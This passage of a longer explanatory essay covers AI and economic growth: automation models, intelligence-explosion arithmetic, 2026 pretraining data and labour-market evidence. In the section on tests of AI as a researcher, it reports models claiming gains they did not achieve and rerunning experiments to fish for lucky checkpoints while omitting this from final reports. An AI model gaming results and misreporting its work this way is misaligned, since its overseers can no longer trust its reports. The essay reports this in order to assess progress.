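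In the faster version, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In slides from May 2026, Jones showed an updated version called "Moore's Law Everywhere", with growth of 13 percent in 2040, a rate at which income would double in less than six years. Jones and Tonetti call even this explosion slow, but people starting their careers now would live through it.

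The two versions differ so much because the economy may be close to a threshold. When the share of human tasks shrinks forever without reaching zero, growth explodes if a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ is above 1. It is approximately

Φ = (0.5 + x/(1 − e)) / 3,

where x is the percentage of remaining tasks that employers automate each year, 0.5 is the assumed yearly improvement in people's own performance, and 3 is the initial growth rate of total output. With e = 0.3, the historical rate of 1.7 percent gives a Φ of just under 1, and the computer industry's rate of about 4 percent gives about 2. An automation rate of 1.75 percent would be enough to cross the line. An economy only a little past the threshold could still take a very long time to explode, though. In the January slides Φ was 1.4, and infinite income was 178 years away.

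### Slow benefits and fast harm

When tasks are weak links, damage to one can lower output far more than improving it can raise output. Take again the task with 2 percent of spending, with an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Making it unlimited raises output by 2 percent, but cutting it to a hundredth of its normal amount lowers output by two thirds. The harm from an attack on payment systems or the electricity grid could therefore far exceed the benefit of a great improvement in either, at least until people found a way around the damage. This is the economic reasoning behind Jones's warning that an AI could help someone cause a disaster long before AI makes everyone rich.

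Jones also estimates how much would be worth spending to prevent such a disaster. American policy commonly values preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that is about 5 percent of GDP a year. Jones acknowledges that the estimate ignores whether the spending would work. He considers $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of American GDP, easy to justify.

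### Acemoglu's multiplication

A well-known low estimate comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, which Daron Acemoglu published in 2024. He calculated the gain in productivity over ten years by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving in cost on those tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critical essay, sets out where the share came from. One study found that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks, and another that automation would pay for itself in about 23 percent of such cases. Together these give 4.6 percent. Acemoglu's result, a gain of at most 0.66 percent, implies an average saving of about 14 percent:

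0.20 × 0.23 × 0.14 ≈ 0.0066.

MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* gives the corresponding rise in GDP as 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade.

Newer AI has made all three inputs out of date. The 20 percent comes from a 2023 study, when chatbots could not work through long projects on their own. The 23 percent comes from research on computer vision, and we can learn little from it about systems that write text and software. The savings come from early experiments with AI assistants that did far less on their own than today's agents.

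Doubling all three of Acemoglu's inputs would raise the gain eightfold, but only to about 5 percent over ten years. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* estimated in September 2025 that AI could substantially affect 40 percent of GDP but would raise GDP by only 1.5 percent by 2035. Even if AI made Acemoglu's 4.6 percent of tasks free, output would rise by less than 5 percent. A much larger gain would require AI to take over most of the economy or to speed up research, an effect Acemoglu's multiplication leaves out.

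### Why critics expect faster growth

Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. He accepts much of the model and thinks it would produce his forecast with his own assumptions. The main one is that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030. Jones and Tonetti think that for at least several decades people will keep some tasks, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. McCluskey expects machines to be more productive than people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires.

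He points out that their data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to reflect much of modern AI, so there is strong reason not to treat the historical rate of automation as a ceiling. His date for robots is harder to accept, because it relies largely on the assumption that AI's rapid progress at mental work will extend to physical work.

McCluskey also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. This is only partly right, because if energy became the scarce input, it would hold back output according to the same formula. But machines can build power stations much faster than the human population grows, so an energy shortage might ease within years.

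Coey questions the assumption in Jones and Tonetti's model that all knowledge is a single stock that improves every task together, because companies would have strong reasons to direct research at the tasks holding them back. With e = 0.5, automating half of the economy doubles both output and the share of spending on each remaining task. A task that once earned 1 percent of income would then earn 2 percent of an economy twice as large, so the reward for automating it would be four times as high.

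*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives some theoretical support for this. In its model, machines improve by collecting data, and when one task cannot easily substitute for another, investment flows to the tasks where data are scarce. But high rewards do not guarantee that the investment will succeed. Parents have paid a great deal for childcare for decades, and a carer can still look after only a few small children at once.

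Coey also suggests treating AI systems as a third kind of worker, alongside people and ordinary machines. Investors could then increase the supply of labour instead of waiting for the population to grow. This would quickly relieve labour shortages in office work, but it would do less for physical work until robots improved. Coey admits that such changes are much easier to suggest than to build into a model. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) mentions a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

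People can also reorganise production so that a weak link no longer matters. The traveller in the earlier example could hold the meeting by video and avoid both airports. Jones and Tonetti allow for new ways of doing a task, but not for dropping it. This may lead them to underestimate growth, because some of the largest savings in the past came from making a step unnecessary, as email did with carrying letters.

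### Measurements that could settle the dispute

The most useful number would be the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Researchers could measure it by choosing a fixed list of tasks, including physical ones, and recording how many hours people spend on each. This would be much better evidence than asking a chatbot about the past. If the share rose from 1.7 to 3.5 percent a year and stayed there, Φ would be about 1.8, close to its value in the faster simulation.

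To estimate the elasticity, economists could track the price of a service that AI makes cheaper and how much people spend on it for the same purposes as before. If the price of translating a page falls to a hundredth of its old level relative to other prices, translation's share of spending should fall to about 4 percent of its old level with an elasticity of 0.3, 10 percent with 0.5, and 63 percent with 0.9. Economists would need to count spending on new uses separately, because it can hide this fall.

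Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis found that the price of AI of a given quality had fallen roughly a thousandfold, according to the abstract reprinted in Taylor's (2026) *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*. Spending on AI has nevertheless risen. With an elasticity below 1, that could happen only if people were finding many new uses for AI. But computers' share of income also rose during the 1990s before it fell, so the present rise may not last.

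Companies could also measure how long whole projects take. If AI writes a program in a tenth of the time but the company releases new versions no more often, the delay lies in testing, approval or deciding what to build. If releases speed up too, the company has sped up those steps or found a way around them.

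## Whether AI that does AI research could speed everything up

Jones and Tonetti's record of automation begins in 1950, and American income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Both periods are short compared with human history, in which growth has sped up enormously at least twice. People who expect AI to speed up growth again usually think this could happen because AI could do the research that makes AI better.

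### Growth before the two percent line

*Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), by the economist Robin Hanson, describes two million years of estimated world output as a few eras, each with its own roughly steady growth rate. Hanson called these eras growth modes. The table uses rounded doubling times from his 2008 essay *Economics of the Singularity*.

| Growth mode | Time for world output to double | Growth in a century |
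|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | About 250,000 years | 0.03 percent |
| Farming | About 900 years | 8 percent |
| Industry | About 15 years | About 100-fold |

Growth became more than 250 times faster with farming and another 60 times faster with industry. After a third jump of similar size, the world economy would double every three weeks to three months.

The early numbers are very uncertain because there is hardly any direct evidence of how much people produced before about 1500. Researchers mostly estimate the population and multiply it by a guess at income per person, usually close to subsistence. Ben Garfinkel argued in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that such figures are too unreliable to show how growth rates changed over the millennia. Two jumps are also far too few to predict the size or date of a third. The last jump was slow by human standards,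 since British income per person grew by less than 1 percent a year for decades after Watt's steam engine.

But the case for a rupture doesn't depend on Hanson's exact numbers. Someone in 1700 who extrapolated from the previous few thousand years would have expected growth to stay below 0.1 percent a year, and would have been badly wrong. The 2 percent trend is a good guide only as long as its causes stay the same.

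In 1993, Michael Kremer, the economist behind the O-ring model, proposed an explanation for the long acceleration in growth. More people have more ideas, and better technology can feed more people, so growth speeds up as the population rises. This loop weakened when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, because extra output no longer produced extra inventors. AI could restore the loop if it can do research, because a richer economy could buy more chips and use them to run more AI researchers.

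### When AI does the research

Whether a machine able to design better machines would cause an intelligence explosion depends on two numbers, though I. J. Good thought it "unquestionably" would.

Let A be the quality of AI, in the sense of how much it can do with a given amount of computing power. If AI does all the research, the research effort grows in step with A. Doubling that effort multiplies the speed of progress by 2 to the power p, where p is the return to research effort. It is often below 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. But every doubling of A also uses up some of the easier ideas, which divides the speed by 2 to the power d. Putting the two together,

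growth rate of A = constant × A^(p − d).

If p − d is 0.2, each doubling of A takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If it is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long. The table shows how far these two cases diverge when the first doubling takes one year.

| Number of doublings | Years needed if p − d = 0.2 | If p − d = 0 | If p − d = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
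| 10 | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| No limit | 7.7 | Never | Never |

In the first case, the waiting times shrink so fast that even an endless series of them adds up to only 7.7 years. In practice, something outside the formula would stop the process before then. In the last case, the loop fades, so fully automating research does not guarantee an explosion. Even a fading loop could change a great deal, because ten doublings take only 20 years and make AI about a thousand times better.

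Nobody knows p and d well enough to say which case applies. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that one can estimate the ratio p/d by dividing the past growth rate of AI's efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. A ratio above 1 is equivalent to a positive p − d.

Estimates of efficiency gains range from a 2.5-fold yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given result in the first stage of training, for the largest models, to a tenfold yearly fall for the whole training process. Leading companies' staff grew two- to threefold a year, and the total stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold. If research effort as a whole tripled each year, p/d (the logarithm of yearly efficiency growth divided by the logarithm of yearly growth in research effort) would be about 0.8 with the low estimate and 2.1 with the high one, so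 the evidence allows either outcome.

People also still do much of the research, so a better AI raises research effort by less than the formula assumes. In a rough calculation that accounts for this, Cunningham and colleagues find that AI progress can keep accelerating without more staff or chips only if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They put the actual figure at about 9 percent since coding agents came out, based on how much AI engineers say the tools help them, and they think it has been rising.

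*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the same threshold as a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease. When the number is above 1, each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of AI. The number can pass 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate. Progress can also be very fast while the number is below 1, for instance because companies are spending more, so fast progress alone is poor evidence that the number is above 1.

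### What could stop the loop

The formula treats research as pure thinking, but AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 percent of its research computing power in 2024 for experiments and only about 10 percent for the final training of its models. A million AI researchers sharing the same chips would spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

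How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If each accounted for half of research costs and the elasticity of substitution were 0.5, unlimited thinking would only double research output under the weak-link formula. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity using ten years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They found that researchers and computing power could easily replace each other in one version of their model, but not in another that allowed for experiments becoming larger as AI models grew. Data on four companies are not enough to tell which version is right.

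AI could relax this limit by choosing its experiments better, or by writing code that gets more out of each chip. But some of those gains are limited. A program that already uses half of what a chip can do can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that is easy to check, such as speeding up existing code, than with designing new kinds of model, which requires expensive trials. Progress could therefore speed up only until the easily checked work has no room left for improvement.

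Data could be another limit. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each combination of training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Inventing better algorithms would therefore mean working on the smaller source of past gains, at least for small models. But AI can also select and write training data, so this may change what AI works on more than it weakens the feedback loop of AI improving AI.

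Two of the economists behind the 15 percent threshold reviewed these limits in a note for METR (2026). They found no overwhelming evidence for any one limit, and concluded that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### From better AI to a faster economy

An acceleration in AI research could stay confined to that field. Software that is very good at improving algorithms might be of little use on a building site. The whole economy can speed up only if progress spreads to other fields.

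In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model this spread through two kinds of feedback. Technological feedback occurs when a discovery in one field helps research in another, and economic feedback occurs when higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

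An invented example shows why connections between fields matter so much. Suppose that 10 percent better software makes new software improvements arrive 7 percent faster, and that the same is true of chips. In either field alone, the growth rate would fall, because improvements would not keep up with the level already reached. Now suppose that 10 percent better chips also make software improvements arrive 4 percent faster, and the other way round. When both fields get 10 percent better, improvements arrive about 11 percent faster in each, and the growth rate rises. Two fields that would each slow down alone can accelerate together. (With many fields, mathematicians put all these percentages in a table and compute its largest eigenvalue, which has to exceed 1.)

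Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI. With software research fully automated and only 5 percent automation in other sectors, growth in the equations became infinite within six years. Bottlenecks did not prevent this as long as machines took over the remaining tasks fast enough. This condition matters because Jones and Tonetti estimated that the historical rate of automation was just below the rate needed for an explosion. The six years are also counted from a point at which AI does all software research, which has not been reached.

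Anton Korinek helped to write both this paper and Anthropic's scenarios for 2030. Even in the extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises labour productivity by well under 1 percent by 2030. The results differ because the models include different things, and Korinek and colleagues give several reasons for the difference.

First, knowledge builds up slowly. If new ideas normally raised productivity by 1 percent a year and AI made research 20 percent more productive, the extra gain would be 0.2 percent a year, or about 0.8 percent after four years. Second, research in the model still depends on physical tasks, such as laboratory work, that AI can't do. Third, each scenario fixes AI's abilities in advance, so better research can't lead to better AI. Korinek and colleagues say their estimate is therefore likely to be a lower bound. It is a sensible estimate of how much AI would add to ordinary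 research in a few years, but it isn't evidence against a feedback loop in which AI research improves AI, because the model leaves that loop out.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist gave unusually direct data on the pace of AI progress (Pachocki, 2026). The data show how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about what comes next. A perplexity of 2 equals the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options. Researchers usually track the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower is better.

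In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) compared 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Researchers would normally expect a slowdown, because each further reduction in loss takes a much larger increase in computing power.

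The sudden change may reflect human research that arrived late, along with spare computing power that OpenAI could finally use. On the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform* that the company had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Three years at the slower rate and nine months at the faster one average about 0.05 a year. On gw's reading, that average is a better guide to OpenAI's underlying speed, which may not have changed.

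Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, partly because the test sample is small. On the same chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 look almost equally good, although GPT-5.2 came nearly three years later and is far more capable.

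Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capabilities. The loss data are good evidence that pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but weak evidence that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. They also don't show how much of the improvement was AI's own work.

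Anthropic has reported that its staff now merge eight times as much code a day as before they had AI. The increase in research is smaller, because people also write less valuable code when coding takes less effort. In a July piece in METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues from this figure that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. That would be a large effect, but people still decide what to try.

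### Tests of AI as a researcher

Epoch AI tested whether AI could do that part as well by asking two models to invent a training technique (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). For comparison, it used a method humans had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

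OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain, but only 15 percent after the testers allowed for how much Sol's method slowed training. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 failed to improve performance, although it claimed it had. Both models reran nearly identical experiments so that a lucky result would make their methods look better. Fable 5 described these reruns in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's final report left them out.

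The training data of two newer models probably included the human method, but neither model fully matched it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by rebuilding part of the method without citing its source. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method and dropped it after several disappointing experiments. The models apparently also had trouble carrying out the right idea once they had it.

The comparison is somewhat harsh, because a published method has succeeded where many other human attempts failed, and most human teams with 3,000 processor hours might not have matched it either. The comparison also covers only one task. But the misleading reports matter whatever the standard, since people have to check every result, and checking takes up much of the time that AI saves.

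Kirgis and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July. They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers.

These tests are more informative than most. METR (2026) notes that many benchmarks of AI research have no human score for comparison, or only what a person achieved in 8 or 40 hours. They also tend to use textbook problems, which an agent may solve well without being able to improve a leading company's highly refined methods. The evidence from 2026 suggests that AI was greatly speeding up the engineering in AI research but was still a poor replacement for the researcher. But both tests used models that predate the autumn's mathematical results, and Owen and Bye stress how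 quickly the models are improving.

### Two forecasts and how to test them

The mathematical results led Dwarkesh Patel to change his mind. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November, he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

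The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. He also put the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029 at about 20 percent, so he doesn't think Patel's future is far-fetched, though the two disagree a good deal about what is likely. In a simple model that Kwa published in February 2026, AI does 99 percent of AI research and development by about 2032, which falls between the two forecasts.

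Mathematics is a useful precedent for AI research only if ideas in AI research are as easy to test. A computer can check a finished proof quickly, so a model can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. Testing a new training method on a small model also takes little computing, but the method may then fail on a large model, and finding out can take weeks on thousands of chips. If small tests turn out to predict large ones well, models should fairly soon be able to do AI research by the same trial and error. Otherwise, the supply of chips will limit how fast the research advances.

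Several results by the end of 2028 could show whether Patel or Erdil is closer to being right. Epoch could repeat its experiment with each new generation of models, comparing them with a range of human methods too recent to be in the models' training data. Patel's forecast implies that by then AI should match most of those methods on the same computing budget, while reporting its results honestly. Scores that levelled off well below those of the human methods would support Erdil's view.

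Pretraining loss should also help. If 2026 was a year of catching up, OpenAI's loss should fall much more slowly once the company has used its delayed research. If the loss keeps falling by 0.156 a year through 2028, that explanation will become hard to believe. Other companies' data would be useful sooner, because OpenAI's delays can't explain a break in a competitor's curve. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on 4 December, includes Anthropic's curve. Companies use different test data, so their absolute scores are hard to compare, but the timing of any change should still be visible.

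A slowdown in the supply of chips would reveal the most about whether AI research by AI can sustain its own acceleration. New AI computing capacity has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and as long as that continues, it is hard to tell whether AI improves because of better research or more hardware. If growth in chips and staff slowed for a year or two and AI still improved faster and faster, this feedback loop would be sustaining itself. If progress slowed too, the loop would still be too weak to keep up the pace without that growth. Companies could provide an earlier answer by publishing what share of their technical advances came from AI, and how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

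## What jobs, pay and productivity show so far

If AI speeds up its own development, the effects should eventually appear in figures for jobs, pay and output. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and by late 2026 the clearest change economists had found was that employers were hiring fewer young people for office work. Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

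Economists usually start by rating each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work a language model could do or speed up. They then compare employment in more and less exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) do this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* with records from the payroll company ADP. They follow the same set of ADP's client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. They sort occupations into five groups, from the least exposed, such as cleaning, to the most exposed, such as software development.

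Between November 2022 and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that the exposed jobs now have 19 percent fewer young workers than they would if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier.

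Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the same two groups of exposed occupations grew by about 10 percent, so whatever hurt the young did not hurt everyone in those jobs. Across all ages, employment grew by 4 percent in the most exposed fifth of occupations and 6 percent in the whole sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 are less than a tenth of the sample, and just over half of them had exposed jobs. Even if AI caused the whole gap among young workers and none of those affected found other work, the missing jobs would be only about 1 percent of the total.

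The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Since 2022, young workers in jobs exposed to AI have become less likely to leave or lose them. Employment fell most in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Anthropic's Claude, and did not fall similarly where they mostly use it to help with their own work. Base pay changed little, though the records don't include bonuses or shares.

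### Interest rates, remote work and education

Other things besides AI changed in 2022. The US central bank began raising interest rates that March, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and were cutting back. Remote work may also have made firms less willing to take on beginners, who learn by sitting near experienced colleagues.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues test such explanations by comparing occupations that are alike in other ways. For firms with records back to 2018, the table shows how much worse employment of 22- to 25-year-olds did in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth.

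| Adjusted for differences in | Gap, in percentage points | Margin of error (95 percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 18 | ±7 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 | ±8 |
| Remote work | 15 | ±9 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 | ±10 |
| All three | 8 | ±11 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, partly because the jobs that suffer most when rates rise, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. The measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss some effects on office jobs. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference. Remote work explains a little of the gap here, but other researchers, using online profiles and job advertisements, found that it explained much more.

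Education is a more serious problem, because adjusting for it halves the gap, and what remains could be due to chance. Something else may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their education during the pandemic. But AI is especially good at the kind of knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's effect. The data can't easily separate these explanations, because no occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35 percent graduates.

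Employment of young people in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed jobs by mid-2020, and had lost that gain by late 2022. If the decline were only a reversal of the pandemic gain, it should have ended there, but relative employment fell by about another 17 points. This makes a lasting cause more likely, though it could be something other than AI.

The size of the national gap is also uncertain. In a large government survey, the gap for 2022 to 2024 was only 2 points, compared with 13 in the ADP data. The two sources closely match in professional, information and financial services, but in education, health and public administration the survey shows exposed jobs growing faster than the others. Some young people may have found work at employers outside ADP's sample. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and warn against treating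 them as the causal effect of AI.

### France, Canada and Denmark

French records show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 study for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, covers more than 1,500 occupations. After November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), which also reports that the difference shrinks with age. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop in exposed occupations at about 75,000 hires a year.

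Young people also left permanent jobs less often, with departures down 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. An employer that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would now hire 72 and lose 77, so its staff would shrink by only five a year despite the drop in hiring. Employers may be hiring less because fewer people leave, or people may be staying because they see fewer openings elsewhere.

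Bergeaud and colleagues also found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. This is evidence against large job losses so far, but successful firms may be quicker to adopt AI and more likely to grow anyway. In a survey by the ECB, the euro area's central bank, firms that planned to invest in AI also planned to hire more people than other firms did.

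Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. The results, published in November, show that employers also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests the decline has a more general cause, such as a weak economy.

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations about their use of AI chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They estimated the chatbots' effects by comparing workers whose employers encouraged their use with workers whose employers did not. Users saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled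 out effects larger than 1 percent. This is stronger evidence about cause than a comparison of occupations, but the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could carry out long tasks. Records of employed people's pay and hours also provide little evidence about people who were not hired.

### What unusual disruption would look like

Occupations grow and shrink even in quiet times. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), Deming, Ong and Summers measured how quickly this has happened since 1880. They divided American jobs into 20 groups and defined "churn" as the sum of the changes in each group's share of employment over a decade, counting gains and losses alike. Between 2012 and 2022, sales jobs fell from 10.8 to 9.1 percent of employment and business jobs rose from 4.4 to 5.8 percent, which together added 3.1 percentage points to churn.

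Churn was highest between 1940 and 1970, when farming's share of employment fell by more than 13 percentage points and transport's fell from 15 to 8 percent as cars replaced railways. It was lowest on record from 1990 to 2017, even though the internet spread during those years. Change sped up after the pandemic, but Deming and colleagues could not tell whether that would last.

By this standard, AI's effect so far is small. Farming lost 20 to 25 percent of its remaining share of employment each decade for about a century. In the ADP data, the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI has lost about 2 percent of its share in three and a half years, a rate of roughly 5 percent a decade. Retail sales jobs lost a quarter of their share between 2013 and 2023, probably because of online shopping. Over the same ten years, the American economy added more than 19 million jobs.

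Anthropic's extreme scenario for 2030 would be far outside this experience. Cognitive jobs would fall from 62 to about 53 percent of employment in about four years. Farming took about twenty years to lose that many percentage points in the mid-twentieth century. Churn also leaves out much of the hardship, since it doesn't measure how many people lost their jobs or how long they took to find others.

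### Growth without much extra productivity

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, or about 1.1 percent over the three months, according to a revised government estimate that Axios reported in November. Business investment in AI and consumer spending both contributed to the upward revision.

Investment raises GDP before anyone benefits from what it pays for. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Imports don't count towards GDP, so the project adds $4 billion during construction, even if the finished building stands empty. An insurer that uses the data centre becomes more productive only later, if the computers help it handle more claims with the same staff. Construction adds to GDP growth only while spending on it keeps rising. France's statistics office attributes a third of American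 growth in 2025 to business investment in digital services and infrastructure (Insee, 2026).

Output per hour, which should rise if AI helps people get more done, was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is close to the average since the Second World War and at the low end of the range for the past two years. The national figure shows no acceleration, though AI may still have helped some firms a great deal, and the effort of reorganising may be hiding some of the gains.

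Workers' share of income is at a record low. In the third quarter, employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, the total income from production. The International Business Times reported in December that 2026 was on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. This measure leaves out what self-employed people earn. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* reports that another measure fell to a record low of 53 percent in the second quarter.

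Most of this decline came before modern AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of labour's share in businesses outside farming fell from about 63 percent in 2000 to about 57 percent in 2016. Economists have attributed the fall to factory automation, competition from imports and the growth of highly profitable companies with few employees. The AI boom may now be adding to it even where AI replaces no workers, because companies that sell chips and computing power can earn very large profits with relatively small staffs. A falling labour share is therefore poor evidence that AI is taking people's jobs.

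### Two views from Anthropic

In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, argued that AI had not materially raised American unemployment. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes both positions.

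McCrory pointed out that unemployment was only 4.2 percent in June and that there were about as many job openings as unemployed people. He also found that unemployment had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude than among other workers. He didn't expect AI to noticeably raise unemployment within a year, partly because Claude does not handle all the tasks of even one occupation in the US Labor Department's database.

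Epoch AI's November test, described earlier, supports that reason. Measured against Epoch's standard for its own employees, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so an employer could not rely on them to find their own mistakes. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, which suggests AI could take over some paid work before it can replace an employee. The tasks also came from one research organisation, and many jobs are easier to standardise.

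McCrory's figures are good evidence that mass unemployment had not begun by mid-2026, but weaker evidence against Amodei's forecast, which runs until 2030. Comparing unemployment by occupation can also miss the people most at risk. American statisticians classify unemployed people by their last job, so the comparison leaves out graduates who have never had one. McCrory accepts that hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI has weakened, and that AI able to automate innovation could change the outlook.

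Amodei's statements about jobs have varied. In May 2026 he suggested that if AI did 90 percent of a job, people could focus on the remaining 10 percent and become ten times as productive. In June he said lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

### Small effects or the start of a steep rise

At first, an effect that will stay small can look the same as one that will soon be very large. Suppose AI had eliminated 0.1 percent of jobs by 2024. In one case the total grows by 0.1 percentage points each year, and in the other it doubles each year.

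| Year | Jobs eliminated, steady increase | Jobs eliminated, yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2026 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 2028 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 2030 | 0.7% | 6.4% |

In 2026 the two cases differ by 0.1 percentage points, and the monthly unemployment rate often moves that much by chance. New jobs building data centres could hide the difference for longer. Steady figures in 2026 are therefore consistent with both cases, but they don't favour the steep rise. If employment is still steady in 2028, a yearly doubling from this starting point will be hard to defend.

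In a survey of about 7,000 French firms early in 2026, 31 percent of those using generative AI said they had already seen productivity gains (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Firms expected larger gains and a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years.

Several indicators would show a steep rise earlier than the overall unemployment rate.

| Indicator | Position in the latest US data | Sign of a steep rise |
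|---|---|---|
| Age of affected workers | Clear gap at 22 to 25, smaller and less certain at 26 to 30 | A gap among people in their thirties and forties |
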